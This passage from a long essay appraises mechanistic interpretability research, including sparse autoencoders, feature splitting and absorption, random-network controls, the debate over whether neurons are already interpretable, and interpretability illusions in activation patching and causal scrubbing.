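Bricken's team used the term *feature splitting* for cases like base64, where three entries replaced one. They conjectured that there is an ideal list of features, which a smaller dictionary summarises more coarsely. In 2025, Patrick Leask and colleagues tested a consequence of this view by training a second SAE on the entries of a first. The second SAE broke an "Einstein" entry into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. If larger dictionaries contain such compounds, enlarging a dictionary does not simply bring it closer to the basic units.

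Splitting can be harmless when it only adds detail. Absorption, which David Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, is worse. They found an entry that appeared to respond to words beginning with S but did not activate on "short", because a separate entry for "short" also represented its first letter. The sparsity penalty encourages this. If the two directions are perpendicular and each has a strength of 1, using both entries incurs a penalty of 2λ. A single entry that points halfway between them reproduces the same activation with a strength of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. An entry's usual description would not mention such exceptions, so someone who relied on a "deception" entry might miss a common kind of deception that had its own entry.

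Dictionaries can also differ by chance. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained SAEs on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting values. In dictionaries of about 131,000 entries, only 30 per cent of the features appeared in both. They concluded that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. Bricken and colleagues found, more encouragingly, that features from two separately trained one-layer models matched much better than neurons did (a median correlation of 0.72 against 0.46). But they compared each feature with its closest match, and even a good match need not be the same feature. Paulo and Belrose also found the older ReLU design more consistent than TopK, which reconstructs activations better.

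### Random networks and random dictionaries

There are thousands of entries to check, so researchers usually have a language model describe the texts that activate each one. A model then uses the description to predict which other texts will activate the entry. Accurate predictions show that the description fits, but not that the network learned anything.

As a negative control, Bricken's team shuffled their model's weights and trained another SAE on the result. It found many entries for single words but few others that made sense. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extended the test to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, scoring 100 entries from each SAE. Entries from randomised networks scored noticeably lower than those from trained ones in the smallest models, but the scores overlapped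 in the largest. Only a control in which the same word received new random numbers each time it appeared scored near chance.

A random network still preserves information about which word it received, and an entry for one word is easy to describe, so the SAE may be describing the random network correctly. Heap and colleagues found that entries in later layers responded to a wider range of words in trained networks, but still to only one or a few in random ones. The standard score, which many papers had offered as evidence of success, largely did not reflect this difference.

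Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the dictionary instead of the network. They first tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When all features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE reproduced about two thirds of the variation in the activations but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. TopK recovered nearly all of them, so the task was possible. With more realistic frequencies, every design reproduced 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK recovered only 43 per cent of the features and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

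They then trained SAEs on real language models but fixed some of the weights at random values. In a gentler version, which they called soft-frozen, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. The table compares fully trained dictionaries with partly random ones, on scales with a maximum of 1.

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
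| Share of variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of predictions from descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting a concept with few entries | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last test involves edits such as making a model output that Paris is in Japan while still outputting that Parisians speak French. The near tie suggests that such edits can succeed even if the SAE's features aren't the network's own.

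But a direction can pick up a good deal of information even if it must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting position. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, unrelated directions have a cosine close to 0. When the directions could not move at all, the share of variation reproduced fell to 0.58, and the editing score to about 0.6. The detection score hardly fell, probably because some of the 73,728 entries will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not of SAEs in general, and the evidence supports no broader claim. Good scores on these four tests are therefore poor evidence for the features behind them.

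### Comparisons with simpler methods

Most users would accept some strange features in an SAE if it helped them with a practical task. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a test of whether SAEs help to detect harmful requests. They trained probes on some jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards, and tested the probes on unfamiliar jailbreaks. They expected a probe that used only a few understandable SAE features to ignore accidental details of the training examples and so work better on new jailbreaks.

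The opposite happened. A probe restricted to a single SAE entry could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 entries could, but it did clearly worse on new jailbreaks than an ordinary linear probe on the raw activations, which was almost perfect. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse, so the SAE had lost some of the relevant information. The team gave SAE research a lower priority because of these results and parallel work.

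Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which was part of that parallel work. They chose conditions in which they thought SAEs would have an advantage: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. On average, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression in all four. Adding SAE probes as an option alongside the simpler methods brought no consistent gain either. Earlier studies had used SAEs successfully, for instance to remove bias from a classifier, but each examined one example in detail and not all had strong baselines.

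In a post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team admitted that promising results had repeatedly misled them. For example, SAEs seemed to identify mislabelled data and accidental correlations, until the team put more effort into simple methods and got similar results. "We really wanted SAEs to win," they wrote, which makes the negative result more credible.

AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in January 2025, tested how well different methods could steer Google's Gemma 2 models to write about a given concept while still following an instruction. Another model graded the results from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored about 0.9 on average, while strengthening the matching SAE entry scored less than 0.2. Even adding the average difference between activations with and without the concept worked better than the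 SAE method.

Dana Arad and colleagues replied later that year that the benchmark had used the wrong entries. Researchers usually choose an entry by the texts that activate it, but those texts do not determine its effect on the output, as with the two "green" features. Choosing entries by their effect made SAE steering two to three times as successful. This repair was not ad hoc, because it depended on a difference between entries that anyone could measure.

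### Did the new designs predict anything?

Many of the variants reproduced activations more accurately for the same number of active entries. Their designers had set out to improve this measure, but it proved a poor guide to whether a dictionary was useful or had found the right features. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* warns that it may not track performance on the tasks people care about, and in Korznikov's artificial data, a dictionary did well on it while missing nearly every feature. A series of such improvements is close to what Lakatos meant by degeneration. Three other designs changed more than this measure.

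*Matryoshka SAEs* address splitting and absorption. The first few thousand dictionary entries have to reconstruct the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them, and so on up to the whole dictionary. A general entry such as "starts with S" therefore can't rely on a later entry for "short". Bart Bussmann and colleagues reported in 2025 that absorption fell, as intended. The nested dictionaries were also better at isolating concepts and at removing one without damaging others, although they reconstructed activations slightly less well. Training had not directly rewarded those two improvements, so they count as modest predictive successes. On the artificial data, Matryoshka SAEs recovered no more features than most other designs, but those features were independent of one another, so the data had little of the general-to-specific structure the design is meant to handle.

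*Transcoders* learn to predict an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single set of activations. A transcoder's entries can therefore stand for steps in a computation. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) argues that these entries are easier to describe, but that is weak evidence when random networks can also score well on ease of description. Anthropic's attribution graphs, which use transcoders that span several layers, provide a better argument. They show how features influence one another, which an SAE's list of active features does not, and they led to the experiment in which suppressing "rabbit" changed the planned rhyme. Of all the repairs, transcoders have the best claim to have predicted something new.

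*Crosscoders* use one dictionary for several layers, or for two models. Anthropic introduced them in 2024, partly to find out what further training adds to a model. A dictionary entry used only by the further-trained model should represent something it learned in that training. In 2025 Julian Minder, Clément Dumas and colleagues checked this by measuring how strongly the supposedly new features were present in the original model. Many were already there, and the sparsity penalty had made them look new. Replacing the penalty with the BatchTopK rule removed most of these errors and left plausible candidates, such as features related to refusing a request. The original claim was wrong in many cases, but it was precise enough to test, and the same measurement could test the repair.

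Nobody has published the random-dictionary test for transcoders or crosscoders, and Korznikov and colleagues warn against assuming that their results apply to these newer designs. Without that test, it is hard to say how much of the newer designs' success depends on finding the right features.

SAEs were not an ad hoc repair when researchers introduced them, because the method implied that dictionary entries would have sensible effects on the network's output and that similar entries would appear in separately trained models. Both predictions had some success. The stronger claim, that a large enough dictionary would converge on the network's true list of features, has held up poorly. Feature splitting, feature absorption and disagreement between SAEs trained from different random seeds all count against it, and no new design has removed all three.

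### Searching for unknown concepts

Kenny Peng and colleagues defended SAEs in 2025 by arguing that critics had tested them on the wrong tasks. The probing and steering benchmarks use concepts named in advance. A person who can name a concept can usually collect examples of it or ask for it in a prompt, so a dictionary learned without labels adds little. It should be more useful when nobody knows what to look for, as with the base64 strings that contained readable text.

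Since this defence came after the failures, it may simply exclude the problems SAEs hadn't solved. But it also implies that SAEs should beat other methods at discovery, which is testable. Some of the same researchers had already compared SAEs with language models that propose hypotheses directly. The task was to find which properties of a text predict an outcome, such as whether people click on a headline or which party a speaker in the US Congress belongs to. The SAE method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings, using a small fraction of the computation. SAEs had lacked this kind of win over a baseline elsewhere.

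However, the experiment taught the researchers about headlines and speeches, not about a neural network. A dictionary can suggest good hypotheses about texts even if its entries do not match the units that any network uses, because people then check the hypotheses against the texts. Likewise, SAEs can help auditors look for hidden problems in a model even with this mismatch, as long as the auditors test each suspicion in some other way.

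## Was superposition the wrong explanation?

Researchers built SAEs because they thought networks run short of neurons and store unrelated features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. The best-known example came from *Zoom In*, a 2020 paper on the image classifier InceptionV1. Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote that paper and now works at the AI startup Goodfire, withdrew the example in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. He argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, and that researchers can mostly study a network's own neurons without first training a second network to untangle them.

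A lot of work depends on the idea he gave up. In the Transformer Circuits Thread in July 2024, an Anthropic researcher recalled thinking a year earlier that superposition was the field's most important open problem. Money is at stake too. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026), OpenAI held talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire, and OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work.

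### The car, the cat and the dogs

In the 2020 example, a neuron that detects cars passed its signal to a group of later neurons that seemed to detect dogs. Cammarata and Chris Olah, who found this circuit in 2019, thought the network was storing the car among the dog neurons so that neurons further on could pick it out again. If so, some later neuron should read that combination of dog neurons, but Cammarata now reports that none does. The team published no other circuit of this kind, and he knows of no other from anyone.

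The supposed dog neurons detect things that face the camera and have two matching sides, as the Chinese technology site Leiphone (雷峰网) explains in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026). Researchers had identified neurons partly by generating the image that activated each one most strongly. The training photographs contained far more dogs than cars, so the generated images tended to look like dogs.

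Cammarata also now thinks that the neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars detects V shapes. Fox faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat excite it, and round things suppress it. The fireboat is better evidence than the cats and cars, because someone who thought of this as a cat-and-car neuron wouldn't have expected that response. But "V shape" is a loose description, which could be stretched to fit even the cat legs that the neuron also responded to in the 2020 paper.

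### Growth instead of packing

Superposition implies that the things a neuron detects can be unrelated. Cammarata proposes that they are related through the neuron's history, because each develops from an earlier one during training. He calls this pattern *recursive generalisation*. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think "iy" and "do it yourself" were unrelated.

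He attributes the remaining illegibility to InceptionV1's design and to poor tools. When he retrained the network with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, he could easily interpret 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer. In the original network, he and his colleagues had found almost no interpretable neurons in that layer. This result alone doesn't show that the old network was free of superposition, since the improvements might have removed it. So he also retrained the original design, followed its least legible neurons, and found them spreading into neighbouring concepts.

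The two accounts make different predictions about a network that is short of space. If superposition is right, a smaller network should mix more unrelated things in each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network over a 300-fold range of sizes, and the small ones had broader neurons instead. For example, a small network had one neuron for cars in general where a larger one had several for different kinds of car. In a more extreme experiment, which Leiphone also describes, he cut one layer from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again from scratch. A single neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

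That second experiment is weaker evidence against superposition than it seems. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, overlapping directions helped only with features that rarely occur together, but curves appear in nearly every photograph. The features in the basic toy networks were also independent, so a neuron could not generalise across them. The smaller versions of the whole network are a better test, because their later layers have to represent rare features.

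Recursive generalisation has its own weakness, which is that enough steps can connect anything to anything. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that starts with rapeseed flowers and spreads to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. The account would explain very little if Cammarata worked out the steps only after seeing where the neuron ended up, but he says he has watched neurons grow during training. Others could check this by looking at a half-trained network and writing down which offshoots they expect.

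Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of what happens inside the best models. Hilton may well be right, but his objection is not evidence for or against the car circuit being an example of superposition.

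### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has neurons. This is different from polysemanticity, where one neuron responds to several features, and from a feature lying along a direction that matches no single neuron. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes several ways that neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. For example, suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, at right angles to each other but rotated by 45 degrees from the neurons. Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition because the layer has as many neurons as features.

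This matters for two results that seem to contradict Cammarata. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on the early layers of the same classifier found curve detectors missing from the set known from single neurons, and split some polysemantic neurons into simpler parts. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, neurons are a worse basis for explanations than principal components, the main directions in which the activations vary. Both results are evidence against treating every neuron as a natural unit. But principal components are at right angles to each other and never outnumber the neurons, so the AlexNet result isn't evidence for superposition, and the missing curve detectors may not be either.

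### Neurons in language models

Cammarata's boldest claims concern language models. He estimates from preliminary audits of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that about 90 per cent of neuron poles (a neuron's positive or negative activations) have one main function, about 7 per cent have two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In 2023, an OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

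Much of that difference may come from how the neurons were measured. The OpenAI figure counts the neurons in GPT-2 for which a short explanation accounted for more than half the variation in activation, 5,203 out of about 307,000. Cammarata looks mainly at strong activations and asks whether they have one main function. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists several criteria that researchers use for a unit with a single meaning, such as firing on a coherent set of inputs or playing one causal role, and notes that a unit can meet one and fail another. Cammarata warns that the number depends on the chosen thresholds.

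His colleagues published firmer evidence in November, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each MLP into many small blocks called experts and uses a router to send each token to a few of them. It lists three results that would have counted against treating neurons as interpretable: single neurons might have no identifiable role, their strongest activations might be too varied to summarise, or descriptions of them might be too vague to predict anything.

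They first removed the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations, which raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. If the loss started at 2, that is a rise of 0.058, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6 per cent less probability. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the network spreads each feature thinly over very many neurons, but it is quite compatible with a feature that uses five neurons strongly and shares them with other features.

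The team then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Using only the description, another model could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. This is an easy test. Random text rarely mentions Colorado, so for a neuron that responds to the state, the description "American place names" would do nearly as well as "Colorado". Heap and colleagues had also found that descriptions of SAE entries can score well in large networks with random weights.

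Two further tests are more impressive. In one, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This undid 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could undo. A description that only got the topic right would not predict the strengths correctly. In the other, they used the descriptions to write new texts, which activated the neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion tokens. The descriptions came first, so they could not have been fitted to these texts. However, the evidence covers strong activations much better than weak ones, and Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

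The research group Transluce has got results similar to Goodfire's. Its paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which first appeared in November 2025, found that neurons give circuits as sparse as those from SAEs. The important step was to use the activations inside the MLP rather than its output, which has already mixed the neurons' contributions together.

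### How many neurons does a prediction need?

The 2.9 per cent figure came from one model. On 28 November inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, reported a test of 23 open models. The testers fixed the permitted rise in loss at 2.9 per cent and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within it. In the Gemma 3 models from Google, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons:

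smallest: 37,000 neurons × 0.379 ≈ 14,000 per token

largest: 1,330,000 neurons × 0.215 ≈ 286,000 per token

The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary, undivided models, with increases ranging from 1.4-fold in Granite to about sixfold in Qwen3. These increases aren't directly comparable, because the Granite models span a fourfold range of sizes and the Gemma models a hundredfold range.

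These counts are not evidence for superposition, because a network could need 286,000 neurons that each have one clear meaning. But even if every neuron were clean in this sense, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand one token, so researchers would still need a way to choose the few that matter to their question.

The test also makes Goodfire's number look less remarkable. Tigges and colleagues did not apply their rule to a shared expert that processes every token. With that expert included, the rule keeps about 18 per cent of the active neurons rather than 7.8 per cent. When all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12 per cent of them to stay within the limit.

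The router can also make an expert neuron look more selective than it is, because the neuron is measured only on the tokens the router sends it. A neuron for food in general might look like a neuron for soup if one showed it only soup recipes. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent selectivity came from the sorting. inneratom-ai has not repeated this test on the model Goodfire used, whose router depends much less on which token it receives, so the result may not hold for that model.

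The choice of texts raises a similar worry. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing the descriptions on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also suggests a good baseline, that an explanation should help us predict what the model will do more accurately than we could by reading the prompt.

### What a neuron adds

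Most studies of neurons ask what makes them fire. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap of Anthropic looked at what neurons do when they fire. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same list of numbers, *w*, to the residual stream:

contribution = activation × *w*

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) uses the J-lens, which translates internal activity into words, to read these contributions. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires both for a question about a password-cracking tool and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is attributed to John. Judged only by its inputs, it would be a textbook polysemantic neuron.

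This approach tests superposition in neurons more directly than counting activations does. If several unrelated features share a neuron, its *w* should contain a little of each, and other neurons must cancel the unwanted parts. A single contribution should then often contain two unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap found this in at most about 1 per cent of the cases they sampled. The main doubt is that the lens could miss a second concept that doesn't translate into words.

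They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network. Each fact was still spread across many neurons, and making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them. But those neurons mostly stood for concepts related to the fact. This suggests how a network might store more facts than it has neurons without superposition, since 20 neurons can form 1,140 different groups of three.

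In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers tested neurons on practical tasks. They chose neurons by their descriptions, the passages that activate them and their J-lens readings, without training anything. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally did better than keyword and similarity searches but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they changed a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. SAEs had also done worse than trained classifiers, but that result counts less against neurons because SAEs take a lot of compute to train and neurons need no extra training.

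### Superposition elsewhere in the network

Even if Cammarata is completely right about neurons, that wouldn't settle whether the residual stream uses superposition. Every neuron in every layer writes to this stream, which is usually narrower than a single MLP layer. The largest Gemma 3 model has 1.3 million neurons, but its stream holds a few thousand numbers. Only a few thousand directions can be at right angles to each other there, so the neurons' contributions have to overlap unless a great many of them write the same things.

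Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, defends this combination of compression in the residual stream and none in the MLP neurons. The stream needs compression much more. If the neurons were compressed too, interference would produce too much noise, and correcting the errors would probably take more resources than the compression saved.

Linsefors also draws on parameter decomposition, the method that Lee Sharkey considered a candidate for the field's next wave. It splits the weights of a layer into a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction and writes another:

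weights = piece 1 + piece 2 + piece 3 + …

Training looks for pieces such that, on any given input, most can be removed without changing the output. If a layer had more mechanisms than neurons, it should need more pieces than neurons. Goodfire's VPD, a recent version of the method, finds fewer live pieces than neurons in the MLPs. This evidence is useful because it doesn't depend on anyone judging whether two topics are related. It isn't conclusive, since the method may miss rarely active mechanisms, just as SAEs lacked features for many London boroughs. It also doesn't show that each piece is one neuron.

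Superposition in the stream would still make it hard to read a network's weights like a program. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two features with overlapping directions can have a strong connection in the weights that does nothing useful or even does harm. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens, and a diagram drawn from the weights alone would include all of them.

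A more radical objection is to an assumption both sides share, that features are directions. If they are, lengthening a vector should produce more of the same behaviour, and adding two vectors should produce both behaviours at once. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found a single steering vector that pushes a model towards four different tasks, depending only on the vector's length, and two vectors that each produce one behaviour but together produce an unrelated third.

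Hewitt found these vectors by searching for ones that behave this way, so they may have little to do with the directions a network uses on its own. He replies that nobody has defined which directions are natural, and he allows that some features may really be linear. His results give reason to doubt that features are directions, but they don't refute it. That claim, unlike superposition, is part of mechanistic interpretability's hard core.

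### Is it progress to give up superposition?

Researchers can drop auxiliary hypotheses repeatedly and keep the hard core, so doing it once doesn't show whether a programme is progressing or degenerating. Lakatos would ask whether the replacement keeps the old successes and predicts something new. The neuron account has made a decent start on new predictions. The results with the fireboats, the small networks that stayed legible and the texts that activated neurons more strongly than any existing text could all have turned out otherwise.

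It has done less to account for the old successes. It doesn't affect the prediction about how loss depends on a model's width, because that prediction concerns the residual stream. But it also has to explain why the median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' one-layer model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Cammarata attributes the improvement since then to better tools and modern models. Using the new tools on the old model could separate the two effects.

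For mechanistic interpretability as a whole, this looks like a modestly progressive change to the protective belt. For superposition and SAEs as a separate programme, it is a serious loss, though the case is stronger for image classifiers than for language models and hardly applies to the residual stream. The hard core would have survived either way, so its survival doesn't count in its favour. The descriptions that let researchers simulate a neuron do give it some support, since it includes the claim that people can understand a network's parts.

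The accounts differ most clearly over which things should share a neuron. Under superposition the choice is nearly arbitrary, except that things that rarely occur together are more likely to share one, while under recursive generalisation the things should be related. An experimenter could test this by mixing pairs of topics that strongly excite the same neuron with pairs drawn from different neurons, matching the two sets for how often the topics occur together. If a judge who doesn't know which pairs are which can't pick out the same-neuron pairs, Cammarata is wrong about language models. If the judge nearly always can, arbitrary packing doesn't explain why neurons look polysemantic. The pairs from different neurons also control for people's tendency to find a connection between any two things. inneratom-ai plan to test Cammarata's 90 per cent figure next by labelling neurons, and they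 could include such pairs.

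## Does the field find and withdraw its own errors?

Lakatos thought that researchers could reasonably stay with a struggling programme if they kept its record public. Cammarata did so when he withdrew his own best-known example of superposition. But newcomers who read the older papers also need a way to find out which results no longer hold.

### Retractions

In most sciences, journals officially withdraw a result by issuing a retraction, a notice attached to a paper they no longer support. Retraction Watch, a site that tracks these notices, had more than 58,000 in its database in April 2025, according to its bulletin *Weekend reads* (2025).

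Journals have retracted papers on explainable AI, but the retractions that are easy to find have little to do with whether the explanations were right. In 2024 *Fire Ecology* retracted two papers that used Shapley values to interpret models of wildfires (Qayyum, Jamil and colleagues, 2024, *Retraction Note*; Qayyum, Abdel Samee and colleagues, 2024, *Retraction Note*). Both retractions followed an investigation into submission, authorship and peer review. The publisher had found similar irregularities in a number of other articles, according to the online version of the second notice.

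On 19 November 2025, *Scientific Reports* published a paper on using SHAP to help diagnose autism. The blog post *Medical Frymbial* describes the paper as seemingly written with AI assistance. The editor added a note nine days after publication, the journal retracted the paper in December, and the preprint's title now begins with *WITHDRAWN* (2025). A publisher also retracted a paper on explaining rainfall predictions because its text may be computer-generated nonsense (*Retraction Notice*, 2026).

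*JMIR Medical Informatics* retracted a study that used deep learning to diagnose autism from genetic variants, citing analytical errors and irreproducible results (*Retraction*, 2025). Retractions for such errors seem to be very rare in interpretability. A complete search might turn up a few, but no journal or conference appears to have retracted a well-known paper on saliency, probing or circuits because its result was wrong.

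This doesn't mean that the results were right, or that anyone hid the errors. Much of the work appears as preprints, company reports and forum posts, which have no editor to retract them. The typical error also calls for a correction that readers will see, rather than a retraction. For example, when Meng's team traced facts to the middle layers of a language model, the measurements were sound, and only the conclusion about where the model stores facts failed.

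### A neuron with three meanings

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked at which sentences most strongly activated one neuron in BERT's last layer, using several collections of text. The top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described historical events, and those from novels described people taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of cases and pockets. Someone who used only one of these collections would have found a clear meaning for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

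To see how common this was, two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing how the team had chosen each set. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets that strongly activated a neuron, but in only 14 per cent of the sets drawn at random. However, both also found a pattern in 82 per cent of the sets picked using a random direction in activation space, so the 80 per cent figure is not good evidence that neurons are meaningful.

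BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to be close together, and so to have something in common, whatever the direction represents. Some directions did keep a stable meaning across datasets, so Bolukbasi and colleagues advised researchers to test on several datasets rather than give up on directions. In 2026 testingthewaters proposed something similar for Goodfire's neuron descriptions, which suggests that such testing had still not become routine.

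### An edit that works for the wrong reason

Interventions were supposed to be safer than reading examples, but they can mislead too. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how with a network that copies its input *x* through three hidden units:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 0 × *h*₁ + 2 × *h*₂ + 1 × *h*₃ = *x*

The unit *h*₁ changes with the input but can't affect the output. The unit *h*₂ could affect the output but is always zero. Only *h*₃ passes the signal on. Now suppose that *x* is 1, and a researcher patches in activations from a run where *x* was 5, but only along the direction halfway between *h*₁ and *h*₂. The two runs differ by 4 in *h*₁ and not at all in *h*₂. The patch spreads this difference over both units, adding 2 to each:

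patched *h* = (3, 2, 1)

output = 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5

The network now behaves exactly as if its input were 5. The researcher would conclude that this direction carries the input, although the network on its own never uses that route.

Something similar happened in GPT-2 small when it had to complete "John bought flowers for" with "Mary". An automatic search found a direction in one MLP layer that, when patched, cut the right name's lead over the wrong one by 46.7 per cent. Yet patching the whole layer slightly increased the lead. When the team removed the part of the direction that can't influence the layer's output, patching cut the lead by only 13.5 per cent. A direction in the residual stream kept nearly all of its effect under the same check, so the search can also find good directions.

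The result also helps explain why Hase's team could edit facts in layers that did not seem to store them. Editing a single layer can activate a dormant route of this kind, whether or not the layer stored the fact.

About two months later, the researchers who had invented the search method replied in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). They rejected the word "illusion" and argued that good directions also fail the check. In the toy network, they took the direction of *h*₃ alone, which everyone agrees is the right one, and removed the part that can't affect the output. Patching along what remained moved the output only from 1 to 1.8, a fifth of the full effect.

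The figure of 1.8 comes from using a shortened direction, since removing part of a direction makes it shorter. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a direction of length 1. Restoring that length makes the patched units (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output 5 again, so the right direction passes the check. But the misleading direction then passes too, because with a single output both directions leave the same remainder. The toy network therefore shows how a patch can mislead, but can't show that the check catches a misleading patch.

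Wu and colleagues had a stronger case about GPT-2. The suspicious direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases. They were used to figures of around 85 per cent, so they would have concluded that the search had found nothing. Makelov's team had argued that several components usually share a task, so one that moves the model halfway to a different answer matters even if it rarely changes the answer by itself. Both points are reasonable, and together they imply that the danger depends on how a researcher measures success, because someone who looked at the average lead instead of changed answers might have published a direction that Wu and colleagues would have rejected.

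The exchange is hard to fault as a way of handling an error. Both sides published calculations that anyone can repeat, and the critics still wrote that the paper had "undoubtedly pushed the field of interpretability forward".

### Scrubbing a circuit

In Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 post from an AI safety organisation, the team turned a stricter test on other people's circuits and on its own. A hypothesis about a circuit implies that some activations are interchangeable. If a component only checks whether a number is greater than 3, its activation for 5 should serve as well as its activation for 8. Causal scrubbing makes swaps of this kind throughout the network at once, wherever the hypothesis permits them, and measures how much of the performance survives:

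recovered = (loss with random swaps − loss with permitted swaps) / (loss with random swaps − normal loss)

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* first tested the standard account of induction heads on a model with two layers of attention. The three parts of the account recovered 51, 79 and 90 per cent when tested separately, but 35 per cent when tested together. The heads turned out to compare several tokens rather than one, and to use information from more of the heads in the first layer. A hypothesis that included these details recovered 86 per cent.

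Before revealing the 35 per cent figure, the team asked some of the researchers behind the original paper to guess it, and their guesses were roughly right. Those researchers evidently had a fair idea of how incomplete the simple story was, at least for a model like this. Someone who had only read about the simple story would probably have guessed much higher.

Redwood's own explanation of a small network that checks whether parentheses balance recovered 72 per cent in its most detailed form. A program that ignored the string and always gave "balanced" a probability of 0.26, roughly the share of test strings that were balanced, would have scored about 87 per cent. The scrubbed network did worse partly because it was very confident when it was wrong. The team acknowledged in a comment that it should have included this comparison in the original table.

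Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later commented under the main post that these negative results had led Redwood Research to abandon interpretability within months. Shlegeris thought the results had little influence on anyone else, partly because the method makes explanations look bad, which gives researchers little reason to use it. Shlegeris also admitted to having been wrong about what the scores meant. Another commenter replied that the explanation of modular addition had held up quite well under the same test. This matters because researchers could not use a test that every explanation fails to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

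### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis had tested thousands of spots without correcting for the number of tests, and at the usual threshold about one test in twenty gives a positive result on pure noise.

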